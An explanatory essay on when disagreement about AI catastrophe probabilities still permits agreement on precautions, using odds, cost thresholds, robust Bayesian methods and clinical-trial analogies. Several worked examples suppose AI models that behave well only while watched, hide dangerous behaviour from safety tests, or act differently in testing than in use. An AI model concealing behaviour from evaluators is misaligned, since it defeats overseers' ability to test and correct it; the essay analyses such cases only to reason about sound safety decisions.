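# When disagreement about the probability of dangerous AI does not change what to do

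## The question and the terms needed to state it

Published estimates of the probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe range from under 0.01%, from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to over 95%, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In ordinary life, people who disagree about a probability can often still agree on what to do. Two engineers who differ tenfold about how likely a bridge is to have a cracked girder will both close it once an X-ray shows the crack. They will probably also both pay for the X-ray, since it costs so little compared with a collapse. The question is which decisions about AI people can agree on in the same way, despite their different estimates.

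People who work on AI safety call a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe a p(doom). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the dangers of AI, treats it as a subjective probability with no standard method of calculation. Each person judges for themselves how soon powerful systems will arrive, how hard they will be to control and how well governments will cope. People also use the term for different outcomes, including extinction, a permanent loss of human control over the future and the collapse of civilisation.

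### Probabilities and evidence

Suppose a company has trained a new AI model and must decide whether to delay its release for more safety work. An engineer there thinks there is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous. That is her *prior*, the probability she gives this hypothesis before considering a particular piece of evidence. A prior can itself rest on years of earlier evidence.

The *odds* of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 5% is odds of 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Odds make it quick to calculate how evidence should change a probability.

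Now the company runs a test that flags 80% of dangerous models and 4% of harmless ones, and the test flags this model. A dangerous model is 20 times as likely to be flagged as a harmless one, and this 20 is the *likelihood ratio*. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after the evidence. For her, 0.053 × 20 is about 1.05, which is a probability of 51%, her *posterior*. A colleague who started at 0.1% does the same multiplication and ends at about 2%. They agree about how good the test is, but her probability that the model is dangerous is still about 26 times her colleague's.

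### Costs and the action threshold

The company can go wrong in two ways. A *false alarm* is taking the precaution when the AI is not dangerous; a *miss* is failing to take it when the AI is. Write F for the cost of a false alarm, M for the cost of a miss and p for the probability of danger. Then:

Expected cost of taking the precaution = (1 − p) × F

Expected cost of not taking it = p × M

The precaution is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × F < p × M, which rearranges to p > F/(F + M).

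The quantity F/(F + M) is the *action threshold*. If a needless delay costs the company $10 million and a miss costs $90 million, the threshold is 10/100, or 10%. The threshold equals k/(1 + k), so it depends only on the *cost ratio*, k = F/M, which is about 0.11 here. An equivalent but simpler rule is to take the precaution when the odds of danger exceed k.

Before the test, the engineer put the probability of danger at 5% and her colleague put it at 0.1%. Both estimates were below 10%, so both would have released the model. After the test, her estimate is 51% and she wants the delay, while his is 2% and he does not. The evidence made them disagree about what to do, even though both updated on it correctly.

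Physicians have reasoned this way for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives the probabilities of disease at which a doctor should order a test or go straight to treatment. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the treatment threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the harm of treating one who does not. With M in place of B and F in place of H, this is the same formula.

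The sensible action can therefore differ from the one that would be best in the more likely case. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that refuses a large credit card transaction even though it is most likely legitimate. Similarly, a person can consistently think that a model is probably harmless and still want to hold it back.

The formula works only if F and M each measure the difference in cost between two actions in the same state of the world. F is how much more the precaution costs than doing nothing if the AI is harmless. M is how much more doing nothing costs than the precaution if the AI is dangerous. Using the whole cost of a disaster as M can make the threshold far too low. For example, the $90 million above might come from a disaster that would cost $1 billion, with a delay that costs $10 million and prevents only a tenth of the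 damage. Releasing a dangerous model would then cost $1,000 million, while delaying it would cost $910 million, including $900 million in damage. If the delay prevented all of the damage, M would be $990 million and the threshold would be 1% instead of 10%. Two people can therefore agree on the probability of danger and the cost of the disaster, but have thresholds that differ by a factor of ten because one of them doubts that the precaution works.

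Elkan gives a related warning about measuring costs from different starting points. A published dataset of German loan applicants assigned a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer, 5 to approving a bad one, and 0 to either correct decision. These costs are inconsistent, because refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same cash whoever the applicant was, and totals calculated from them are wrong. The bank's decision is unaffected, because the threshold for refusing a loan depends only on the difference in cost between approving and refusing each type of applicant. Whether one counts a good loan as a profit of 1 or its refusal as a loss of 1, the bank should refuse once the probability of default exceeds one in six.

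### Two hypotheses that share a name

"Dangerous AI" can mean that a particular model has a dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone build a weapon, or a dangerous disposition, such as behaving well only while it is being watched. It can also mean that AI will cause a catastrophe within some span of years. People switch between these meanings in conversation, but the probability of one can be very different from the probability of the other. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe, or p(doom), at 50% may see a 1% chance that next month's model is dangerous, while someone with a p(doom) near zero may be quite sure that the same model can break into computer networks.

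The evidence also differs. A company can test a model, and can test other models in which it planted dangerous features, so it could at least estimate a likelihood ratio. Catastrophe over decades has no series of past cases to study. *The AI Risk Spectrum* says that estimates of it rest on theoretical arguments, expert judgment and reasoning about scenarios that have never occurred. The available actions differ too, since a company worried about one model can delay it, restrict it or watch it more closely, while a government worried about catastrophe this century considers research budgets, licensing laws and treaties.

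Using a p(doom) as the p of the formula also creates a technical problem, because precautions change the probability of a catastrophe, whereas a model's disposition is the same whether or not anyone takes them. Djulbegovic and colleagues found the same problem with blood clots, where doctors often define the disease by the very event that treatment should prevent. If the outcome enters both the probability and the harms, it is counted twice. They propose estimating how likely the event is without treatment, and treating when that risk exceeds the harm of treatment divided by the fraction of the risk that treatment removes. In the example above, the delay does 1% as much harm as the disaster and removes a tenth of the risk, so the threshold is 0.01/0.1, which is again 10%.

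The relevant number is the probability of catastrophe if nobody takes the precaution. Many published p(doom)s already allow for what people will do in response. A reader commenting on an essay about such estimates used asteroids to show why this matters. If humanity would certainly deflect an incoming asteroid, the overall probability of extinction by asteroid is about zero, but somebody still needs to deflect it. The reader added that it is hard to say what "no precaution" would mean for AI, because companies make their systems controllable partly in order to sell them. This complicates any use of these numbers, though less for a specific precaution, such as a one-month delay, than for "AI safety" as a whole.

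### Agreeing on a number, an action, a direction and a size

People who agree on the probability of dangerous AI can still disagree about what to do. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) observed that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI had all mentioned figures of roughly 10 to 25% while their companies kept building AI. Other people with the same estimates want development to stop. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, presented her estimate of 15% as a sign of techno-optimism. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor write that her estimate is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call optimistic.

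Some apparent disagreement about probability is actually about the downsides of precaution. *Why They Disagree* (2025) classifies the arguments people make about AI risk, and traces part of the dispute to different standards of evidence and to whether precaution is premature or overdue. Four of the sceptical speakers argue that fear of doom leads to harmful restrictions and draws attention away from more concrete harms. That claim is about F, and someone with a p(doom) of 20% could accept it. Five argue that nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and other known threats are more credible. This reflects partly a low p and partly a view that the effort could do more good elsewhere. Two argue that nobody can validly assign a probability without earlier occurrences and a known mechanism.

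The philosopher Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that how sure one must be before accepting a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. One should therefore demand more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required before they ruled out an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in those terms. The usual reply is that scientists should report the probability and leave the decision to others. Rudner answered that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that it is the right one, which also requires a judgment about how serious a mistake would be.

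The threshold formula assumes that people judge how likely a harm is separately from how bad it would be, and in practice they may not. Someone who rounds p upward because a miss would be terrible, and then compares it with a threshold that is low for the same reason, has counted the severity twice. Narayanan and Kapoor see a version of this problem in forecasting tournaments, where some scoring rules penalize underestimates of rare events so heavily that an unsure forecaster does best to report the high end of her range. This doesn't make the formula wrong, but it is a reason to prefer conclusions that hold over a wide range of p to those that need an exact value.

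People can also agree on the direction of a policy and disagree about its size. For example, three safety projects might cost $1 million each and prevent damage of $1,000 million, $50 million and $5 million if the danger is real. Dividing cost by damage prevented gives probability thresholds of 0.1%, 2% and 20%. Someone who puts the probability of danger at 1% funds one project, someone at 10% funds two and someone at 50% funds all three. All of them favour spending something, but their budgets range from $1 million to $3 million. A question of size can be divided into yes-or-no questions, each with its own threshold, so people with different priors can agree on the cheapest and most effective measures and disagree on the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor think probability estimates do the most harm when they are used to decide the size of a policy. They note that if billions of lives are at stake,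 even a 1% risk would imply raising spending by orders of magnitude and considering a halt to AI development, and they do not think anyone has grounds for the 1%.

They advise governments to adopt policies that are "compatible with a range of possible estimates" and helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. In the terms above, the false-alarm cost F of such a policy is zero or negative. If the policy also does some good when the danger is real, it is the better choice either way, and choosing it doesn't require a probability estimate. A reader of the essay objected that this checks only the low end of the range, and that one should also ask whether the policies are adequate if the risk is high. The objection is fair, because a policy can be worth adopting at every probability and still fall far short of what the higher probabilities call for.

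Most precautions have some downside if the AI turns out to be harmless. For these, the prior can stop mattering in two ways. The evidence may be so strong that people with very different priors all end up on the same side of the threshold, as when the X-ray shows the crack. Or one error may be so much worse than the other that the threshold lies below every prior anyone seriously holds, or above all of them, as with the decision to pay for the X-ray. The second way can be abused, because anyone who treats a miss as infinitely bad lowers the threshold to zero and can justify any precaution. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor compare some arguments about extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God.

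Which priors count as seriously held is itself a judgment. The *prior range* runs from the lowest to the highest prior that people treat as credible in a given decision. The evidence and costs lie in the *prior-insensitive region* if every prior in the range leads to the same action, and in the *contested zone* if different priors lead to different actions. In the company's case, the range was 0.1% to 5% and the threshold was 10%, so the decision began in the prior-insensitive region. The flag from the test moved it into the contested zone.

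## How strong evidence or unequal costs make the prior irrelevant

Suppose several people must decide together whether to take a precaution. Write L for the lowest prior odds any of them holds, H for the highest, and R for the likelihood ratio of their evidence. After the evidence, the least worried person has odds of R × L and the most worried has odds of R × H. Each of them wants the precaution if their own odds exceed the cost ratio k. Two conditions follow:

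Everyone takes the precaution if R > k/L.

No one takes the precaution if R < k/H.

When R lies between k/H and k/L, the decision is in the contested zone.

Dividing the upper end of that zone by the lower end gives (k/L)/(k/H), which is H/L, so the zone's width depends only on how far apart people started. A better test doesn't change the width, but it gives likelihood ratios further from 1, which are more likely to fall outside the zone. A change in costs moves both ends by the same factor.

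Without evidence, the likelihood ratio is 1, so everyone takes the precaution if k is below L, and no one does if k is above H. Evidence and costs enter the same inequality, so making the evidence ten times stronger has the same effect as cutting the cost of a false alarm to a tenth. A company that can't build a better test for dangerous models may still be able to find a cheaper precaution.

### A model release with three priors

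Suppose a safety researcher with a prior of 50% joins the engineer, who gave 5%, and her colleague, who gave 0.1%. Their prior odds are about 1, 0.053 and 0.001. Suppose also that a needless delay is one-hundredth as bad as a miss, so k is 1/100 and the action threshold is about 1%.

All three will withhold the model if the likelihood ratio is above about 10, and all three will release it if the ratio is below 0.01. They disagree between those values, a range that spans a factor of about 1,000. With no evidence, the ratio is 1, and the colleague would release the model while the other two would not.

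They then run a test that flags 90% of dangerous models and 4.5% of harmless ones. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 20, and a pass has one of about 0.1.

| Prior | After a flag | After a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (colleague) | 2%, withhold | 0.01%, release |
| 5% (engineer) | 51%, withhold | 0.5%, release |
| 50% (researcher) | 95%, withhold | 9%, withhold |

A flag settles the matter. A pass changes the engineer's decision but not the researcher's, even though it cuts the researcher's probability from 50% to 9%. A flag and a pass are about equally strong evidence, but the cost ratio is much closer to the colleague's prior odds than to the researcher's. The odds must shift by a factor of 10 to persuade the colleague to withhold the model, and by a factor of 100 to persuade the researcher to release it. If k were 0.11, as in the previous section, the ends of the zone would be about 110 and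 0.11, so a pass would just settle the matter and a flag would not.

The three can agree and still be wrong, because the test flags 4.5% of harmless models and they would withhold all of those models.

One can also do this calculation without first deciding whose priors count. *Sensitivity of Decisions to Probability Estimation Errors*, an operations research paper, examines how far a probability estimate must move before a different action becomes best. Here the break-even prior odds are k/R. After a flag, these are 0.0005, so anyone whose prior was above 0.05% should withhold the model. After a pass, the break-even prior is about 9%. A sceptic may find it easier to judge whether his prior is really below 0.05% than to defend an exact prior.

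### Agreeing on the action without agreeing on the probability

Statisticians first studied a stronger kind of agreement. In 1963 Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage described "stable estimation." With enough data, only a narrow range of values for the unknown quantity can plausibly explain the data, and anyone whose prior is fairly smooth over that range ends up with nearly the same posterior. Edwards, Lindman and Savage wrote that often "there is no practical need to attend to the details of your prior opinion" (quoted in Owhadi and Scovel 2015, *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*).

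People can agree on an action without having similar posteriors. After the flag, the three posteriors are 2%, 51% and 95%, and the researcher's odds are still 1,000 times the colleague's. The three people agree on what to do because all their posteriors are above 1%.

Similar posteriors don't guarantee the same decision either. In *On the Robustness of Imprecise Probability Methods*, Cattaneo (2013) considers someone who has seen six successes in seven trials and must bet on the next trial at odds of 4 to 1. Betting on success pays only if its probability is above 80%. Two standard priors for someone who knows almost nothing, proposed by Thomas Bayes and Harold Jeffreys, give probabilities of 77.8% and 81.3%, so they lead to opposite bets. After 600 successes in 700 trials, they would give 85.6% and 85.7%, and the choice of prior would no longer affect the bet.

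*Stable Decision Problems* (Kadane and Chuang, 1978) brought losses into the analysis. It calls a decision problem stable if small errors in a person's probabilities and losses lead to only a small increase in expected loss. An earlier version with the same title (Kadane and Chuang, 1976) works through a choice between two actions and arrives at the same threshold, F/(F + M). Close to the threshold, a tiny change in probability can reverse which action is best, but choosing the wrong one adds little expected loss because the two actions are nearly equal in expected loss.

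The one exception is when someone puts a lump of probability exactly on the boundary between the two hypotheses. Suppose a company calls a model dangerous if its risk score is above a certain line, and an analyst gives a 40% chance that the score is exactly on that line. Lowering the line even slightly then moves the whole 40% from "harmless" to "dangerous". If the action threshold lies between the probabilities of danger before and after the shift, a trivial change of definition can change the decision and cause a large loss.

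The same reasoning shows how much each person in the contested zone thinks is at stake. After the pass, the engineer expects withholding the model to be worse than releasing it by about half the harm of a false alarm, and the colleague expects it to be worse by about one false alarm. The researcher expects releasing it to be worse than withholding it by about eight false alarms. This is an argument for letting the most worried person decide, but a group that adopted that rule would reward people for exaggerating their estimates.

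*Robust Bayesian analysis*, which the statistician James Berger did much to develop, makes these checks systematic. The analyst chooses a class of priors, finds the posterior under each one and looks at the range of results. Mȩczarski (1993), in *Stability and Conditional Γ-Minimaxity in Bayesian Inference*, describes the width of that range as the natural measure of sensitivity to the prior. If the range is narrow, errors in the prior matter little. For a yes-or-no decision, a wide range is also harmless if the decision threshold is outside it.

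The answer depends on the class of priors, though. For the same bet, Cattaneo lets the prior probability of success be anything between 0 and 1, but fixes how much weight the prior has compared with the data. If the prior counts as much as a third of a trial, the posteriors run from 82% to 86% and everyone bets on success. If it counts as much as one trial, they run from 75% to 87.5% and people disagree about how to bet. Both weights may seem modest, and he sees no way to choose a class of priors without some arbitrariness.

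### Disputed costs

So far everyone has had the same cost ratio. But Kadane and Chuang recall that, in subjective Bayesian theory, nobody can tell anyone else which costs or probabilities to have. If people's cost ratios differ, the safe procedure is to use the one least favourable to the conclusion. Everyone takes the precaution if R exceeds the highest k divided by L, and no one does if R is below the lowest k divided by H.

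This can widen the contested zone a great deal. If the cost ratio could be anything from 1/1000 to 1/10, all three people would agree to withhold the model only if the likelihood ratio were above about 100, and agree to release it only if the ratio were below 0.001. The zone now spans a factor of 100,000, and the flag is no longer enough to bring all three to the same decision.

That check may be too strict, because it pairs every prior with every cost ratio, while each person has only one of each. Dividing someone's cost ratio by their prior odds gives their threshold, the likelihood ratio at which they would change their mind. If the colleague's cost ratio is 1/1000 and the researcher's is 1/10, their thresholds are about 1 and 0.1, a factor of ten apart. If the cost ratios are swapped, the gap is the full factor of 100,000. The second pattern is probably more common in arguments about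 AI. Several of the sceptics in *Why They Disagree* doubted the danger and also thought that precautions were harmful.

### More than two actions

A company can also release a model with restrictions, so it may need to compare several actions under several priors. The philosopher Isaac Levi called an action *E-admissible* if it is best under at least one prior in the range. The statistician Peter Walley's weaker criterion, *maximality*, requires only that no single alternative is better under every prior. As Cattaneo points out, if either criterion leaves only one action, that action is best under every prior in the range. This condition defines the prior-insensitive region for any number of actions.

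Suppose a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 100. A restricted release costs 0.1 if the model is harmless, because it annoys some customers, and 20 if the model is dangerous, because the restrictions prevent most but not all of the damage. The restricted release then has the lowest expected cost for anyone whose probability of danger is between about 0.12% and 4.3%.

Before the test, none of the three people would choose the restricted release, because the colleague's prior is just below the range where it is the best option and the other two priors are above that range. The restricted release is therefore not E-admissible for this group. It is still maximal, because the colleague prefers it to withholding the model and the others prefer it to a full release. If someone with a prior of 2% joined them, it would become E-admissible too.

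The extra option can also break an agreement. After the flag, the colleague's probability is 2%, so he now prefers the restricted release to withholding the model. All three would withhold it only if the likelihood ratio were above 45, rather than 10. They can never all choose the restricted release, because it is the best option only over a 36-fold range of odds and their odds span a 1,000-fold range. An intermediate action can be everyone's first choice only if it is best over a range of odds at least as wide as the range of prior odds.

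### Graded actions

Some decisions are about an amount, such as how many people to employ. Different priors then nearly always lead to slightly different amounts, so it matters how far apart they are. Kadane and Srinivasan (1996), in *Bayesian Robustness and Stability*, show that if costs change smoothly and the problem is stable, the best amount also changes smoothly with the prior. They use the rate of this change to measure how sensitive the decision is to the prior.

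Mȩczarski gives the example of estimating the average of a random count. Suppose a company needs one investigator for each serious incident it expects per month. One manager expects 2 incidents a month and another expects 8, and each is as confident as if they had already seen one month of data. The company then records 10 incidents in a month. The managers' best estimates become 6 and 9, so the gap falls from 6 investigators to 3. More evidence does narrow the disagreement in this kind of decision, and after eleven months of data the gap would be half an investigator.

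Mȩczarski also derives a compromise, which here is 7.75. The expected squared error at 7.75 is the same under both managers' beliefs, and any other number would increase it under at least one manager's beliefs. The compromise is slightly above the midpoint because the manager who expects more incidents is also less certain about their number.

A small change in the prior can have a large effect if the possible values have no upper limit. Kadane and Chuang prove that estimation with squared error is then unstable whatever the person believes. For example, adding a one-in-a-million chance that the unknown quantity is a million barely changes the prior but raises the average by about 1. Similarly, adding a one-in-a-million chance that a miss would be a million times worse than people thought doubles the expected damage from a miss and halves k. No feasible experiment could test a probability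 that small. Kadane and Chuang also prove that problems with a bounded and suitably continuous loss are stable under any beliefs. An analyst who wants a conclusion that is safe from such additions therefore needs to defend an upper limit on the damage.

### Priors of zero and one

Someone with a prior of exactly 0 has odds of 0, and no evidence can change this. If such a person is in the group, k/L is infinite and no test result can make everyone take the precaution. If someone has a prior of exactly 1, no test result can make everyone release the model. Extremely small priors are almost as hard to overcome. At k = 1/100, a person with a prior of one in a billion needs a likelihood ratio above 10 million to take the precaution.

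A group could avoid arguments about the prior by allowing every value from 0 to 1, but *On the Suboptimality of the Generalized Bayes Rule and Robust Bayesian Procedures* (Augustin, 2003) shows that updating this full set on any test result gives the full set again. If the group then chooses the action with the smallest worst-case loss, it will do the same thing whether or not the test flags the model.

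For example, suppose a false alarm and a miss each cost $10 million. If the group still allows every probability of danger after the test, its best option under a worst-case rule is to toss a coin, whatever the result. This has an expected cost of $5 million whether the model is dangerous or harmless. If the group had agreed before the test to withhold a flagged model and release an unflagged one, the expected cost would be $450,000 for a harmless model and $1 million for a dangerous one. Planning in advance and deciding afterwards lead to equally good choices with a single prior, but they may not with a set of priors and a worst-case rule. People who can't agree on a prior therefore have a reason to agree on a plan before they see the results.

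### Several kinds of danger under one name

The calculations above used a single probability that the test flags a dangerous model. But "dangerous" may cover several kinds of model, which the test catches at different rates. *Reconciling Bayesian and Frequentist Evidence* (George Casella and Roger Berger, 1987) compares the hypothesis that an unknown quantity is at most zero with the hypothesis that it is above zero. Each hypothesis contains many possible values, so its posterior probability depends on how the prior is spread over those values.

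Suppose that some dangerous models are careless and the test flags 95% of them, while others hide their behaviour and the test flags only 5%. It flags 4.5% of harmless models, as before. The engineer thinks 90% of dangerous models are careless, and her colleague thinks 90% of them hide. They agree on how often the test flags each kind of model, yet a flag has a likelihood ratio of 19 for her and 3 for him. His probability of danger after a flag is about 0.3%, which is below the 1% threshold, so not everyone would withhold a flagged model any more.

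Repeating a test can also add little evidence. For the engineer, one pass has a likelihood ratio of about 0.15, and ten passes together have a ratio of about 0.095, even if the test's errors on each kind of model are independent from one run to the next. The first pass already rules out most of the careless dangerous models, and those that remain are mainly the kind the test can't detect. Ten fully independent pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 0.15, would practically rule out danger. The ratio for ten passes is instead close to 0.1, the share of dangerous models that she thought would hide. Her estimate of that share is a second prior, which this test can do very little to correct.

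The disagreement is harmless if the likelihood ratio is large enough for each kind of danger. That condition fails here because a flag has a ratio of only 1.1 for models that hide. The group would need a different test, or other evidence about how common such models are.

The same problem arises when people try to complete a list of dangers by adding "something else". They can give "something else" a probability, but they also need to estimate how likely the test would be to flag it, which is hard for a danger that nobody has described.

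### Disputes about the evidence

Kadane and Chuang see no reason to think that people know the likelihood any better than the prior. If the parties' likelihood ratios for the same result can differ by a factor of 10, the least favourable ratio has to satisfy the condition. The gap between guaranteed agreement on the precaution and guaranteed agreement against it then grows by another factor of 10.

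People can even disagree about which hypothesis the evidence supports. *Converging and diverging views* (2009) reproduces a passage in which the physicist E. T. Jaynes asks whether two people who receive the same information must come to agree. Suppose a company announces that its model is safe. One listener thinks companies make this announcement for 90% of harmless models and 10% of dangerous ones. Another thinks they make it more often when they have something to hide, for 30% of harmless models and 60% of dangerous ones. If both start at a 5% probability of danger and update correctly, the first ends at 0.6% and the second at 9.5%. At k = 1/100, both would have withheld the model before the announcement, but only the second still would afterward.

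More data of the same kind may not resolve this. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues, 2024) studies a policy maker whose experiment took place in a different population from the one she must treat. She knows only the most that the treatment's effect could differ between the two populations. If the experiment finds a benefit of 1 and the difference could be as large as 3, the effect in her population is between a harm of 2 and a benefit of 4. An infinitely large experiment would leave her with the same range. A company has the same problem if its AI models may behave differently in tests and in use.

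They find that treating only part of the population can be the best choice in such cases if the aim is to limit the worst-case regret, meaning the shortfall from what would have been best in hindsight. With these numbers, she would treat two-thirds of the people, which limits the average regret to 4/3 per person whether the treatment helps or harms. The regret could be 2 per person if she treated everyone and 4 if she treated no one. Partial treatment only makes sense if the harm is proportional to the number of people treated. If a single malicious user could cause all the damage, releasing a model to only two-thirds of customers would not reduce the damage by a third.

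### Brittleness

Much of the confidence that data will overwhelm the prior comes from theorems about large samples. For instance, if each observation has only finitely many possible outcomes and the prior doesn't exclude the truth, the posterior converges on the truth as data accumulate. With infinitely many possible outcomes, it may not. Owhadi and Scovel argue that convergence theorems have made some people overconfident. They call Bayesian inference brittle because priors that share every feature an analyst has specified can still give very different answers from the same data.

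In one of their examples, an analyst wants to know how much of an unknown probability distribution over values between 0 and 1 lies at or above 0.75. She specifies only that she expects the distribution's average to be 0.375. Before she sees any data, the expected share at or above 0.75 is therefore at most 50%. After she sees the data, some priors that meet the same condition put that share at practically 100%, however many observations she has, provided she has recorded them precisely enough.

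These priors are very contrived, because they make the observed data almost impossible except under distributions that put nearly all their probability above 0.75. One could object that nobody holds such a prior and that it could be constructed only after seeing the data. Owhadi and Scovel test a version of this objection by limiting how much the probability of the data can vary from one candidate distribution to another. If every candidate must give the data the same probability, the upper bound stays at 50%, but then nobody can learn anything from the data. If the probabilities can range from half to twice a reference value, the bound rises to 80%, and if they can range from a tenth to ten times that value, it rises to 99%. If the limit applies to each observation separately, the bound approaches 100% as observations accumulate.

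These numbers follow from the same multiplication of odds as before. When two distributions can each differ from the reference by a factor of 2 in opposite directions, the likelihood ratio between them can be 4. Prior odds of 1 to 1 then become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Brittleness is therefore an extreme form of the problem with several kinds of danger, in which the analyst has put almost no limits on what each hypothesis can contain. It is compatible with the convergence theorems because they fix one prior and let the data grow, whereas Owhadi and Scovel fix the data and search for the worst prior.

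The three people in the release example can ignore brittleness if they have agreed which kinds of model count as dangerous, how common each kind is and how often the test flags it. But brittleness matters if they are asking whether the model could do serious harm in any situation it might encounter, because there are endless ways it could, and some of them would produce exactly the test results they have seen.

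## How medicine acts when priors are contested

Doctors often have to treat a patient while they still disagree about the diagnosis. Medical researchers have to decide when a trial has produced enough evidence to persuade colleagues who expected a different result. Both groups have developed rules that apply the two conditions from the previous section to these situations.

### Leave alone, test or treat

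The treatment threshold in the first section assumed that the doctor had no more tests to order. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* adds a test as a third option. As before, F is the harm of treating a healthy patient and M the harm of leaving a sick one untreated. The test flags a share s of sick patients and a share f of healthy ones, and it does some harm T of its own, such as a reaction to a dye. If the patient has the disease with probability p, the expected costs are:

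Leave alone: p × M

Treat: (1 − p) × F

Test and follow the result: p × (1 − s) × M + (1 − p) × f × F + T

Testing is better than leaving the patient alone if p is above the *testing threshold*, (fF + T)/(fF + sM). It is better than treating straight away if p is below the *test-treatment threshold*, ((1 − f)F − T)/((1 − f)F + (1 − s)M). If the test is harmless, the testing threshold, written as odds, is the ratio k = F/M divided by the likelihood ratio of a positive result, and the test-treatment threshold is k divided by the likelihood ratio of a negative result.

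*The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a primer for clinicians, reports that an exercise test for coronary artery disease flags about 70% of people who have the disease and 15% of those who don't. If treating a healthy patient is exactly as bad as failing to treat a sick one, and the test does 5% as much harm as either mistake, the testing threshold is 0.20/0.85, or 24%, and the test-treatment threshold is 0.80/1.15, or 70%.

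About 90% of men with typical angina, chest pain closely linked to exertion, have coronary artery disease. After a normal test the probability is still 76%, so a doctor would treat them anyway and has no reason to order the test. For men whose pain follows exertion less predictably, the probability is about two-thirds, which is in the middle zone where a test can change the decision. An abnormal result raises it to 90% and a normal one lowers it to 41%. At the other extreme, someone without symptoms might have a prior below 0.1%, and even an abnormal result could leave the probability below 1%.

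Suppose two doctors examine the same patient, and one puts the probability of disease at 30% while the other puts it at 60%. Without a test, the first would not treat and the second would. But both estimates are in the middle zone, so both doctors want the test. If it is positive, their probabilities rise to 67% and 88%, and both treat. If it is negative, they fall to 13% and 35%, and neither does. Any two doctors in the middle zone will make the same decisions if they agree on the harms and benefits of testing and treatment and trust the test equally, because the test is only worth ordering for someone who would treat only after a positive result. Doctors at 10% and 90% would still disagree after the test, since the first would not treat even if it were positive and the second would treat even if it were negative.

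The middle zone narrows as the test becomes more harmful, and in this example it disappears once the test does more than 27.5% as much harm as a needless treatment.

The calculation also assumes that a test has only two results. Mungan points out in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that many tests give a range of readings, and that the best cut-off between positive and negative depends on the prior. Doctors who ignore this will test too little. For example, a severely abnormal reading might occur in 20% of sick patients and 1% of healthy ones. That reading would raise the probability of disease to 69% for the doctor who starts at 10%, so she might want the test after all if it did almost no harm.

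Doctors who disagree about the probability of a disease can also agree on treatment simply because missing the disease would be much worse than treating it unnecessarily. Some patients who may have a blood clot in the lung are allergic to the dye needed for the definitive test. According to *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, many physicians say they would give such a patient blood thinners even if the chance of a clot were as low as 5 to 10%. Doctors with that threshold would all treat the patient, whether they put the chance at 15%, 40% or 80%.

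Even in medicine, the treatment threshold itself can be in dispute. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports no consensus on how to determine it. The threshold also depends on the patient, because withholding treatment does more harm to someone who is severely ill.

### Convincing the sceptic and the enthusiast

The people running a clinical trial have to decide when to stop it. If they stop late, more patients get the worse treatment, but if they stop early, other doctors may not be convinced. *Bayesian Approaches to Randomized Trials* (Spiegelhalter, Freedman and Parmar, 1994) proposes judging the results from the point of view of two imaginary doctors.

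The sceptic's prior is centred on no difference between the treatments and gives only a 5% chance that the new one is better than the trial's designers hoped. For a typical design, this prior is about as strong as the evidence from a quarter of the planned trial, if that quarter had shown no difference between the groups. The enthusiast's prior is centred on the benefit the designers hoped for and has the same spread, so it gives a 5% chance that the new treatment is worse than the old one.

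If a new drug is toxic or expensive, doctors will want it to be better than the old treatment by some margin before they switch. The *range of equivalence* accounts for this. It is the range of differences between the treatments within which doctors have no clear preference. Below it they would prefer the old treatment, and above it the new one. Spiegelhalter and colleagues chose not to put explicit values on the outcomes because they thought the consequences of stopping a trial and announcing a result were too uncertain.

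They recommend looking at the sceptic's posterior before stopping a trial whose early results show an effect, and at the enthusiast's before stopping one whose early results show little or no effect. A trial then stops early only if the data would persuade someone inclined to doubt them.

One of their examples is a British trial of misonidazole, a drug that doctors hoped would make radiotherapy more effective against head and neck cancer. About a year in, the drug was found to cause serious nerve damage more often than expected. Clinicians decided that the drug was worth this risk only if it raised the share of patients whose tumour was under control after two years from 25% to 40%. That corresponds to a *hazard ratio* of 1.51, meaning that tumours would escape control 1.51 times as fast without the drug as with it. By September 1981, after 108 tumours had escaped control, the estimated ratio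 was 0.90, with a 95% interval from 0.62 to 1.31.

| Prior | Chance of a worthwhile benefit, before the data | Hazard ratio, after the data | Chance of a worthwhile benefit, after the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 4% | 0.94 | 0.1% |
| Enthusiast | 44% | 1.09 | 1.6% |

The enthusiast still thought the drug probably helped a little, and the sceptic thought it probably did slight harm. Neither saw much chance that it helped enough to justify the nerve damage. The Medical Research Council stopped the trial without using these methods, and the analysis came later.

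A trial of levamisole and fluorouracil after bowel cancer surgery shows the opposite problem. The treatment had to cut the death rate by at least a quarter to justify its toxicity and cost. After 192 deaths, the data alone gave a 78% chance that it did. The enthusiast would have put the chance at 74% and the sceptic at 35%. The sceptic was almost sure the treatment worked, seeing only a 1.5% chance that it was worse than no treatment, but was not convinced it worked well enough. Spiegelhalter and colleagues suggest that the trial might have continued, noting that European doctors had not adopted the treatment and were still running trials of it.

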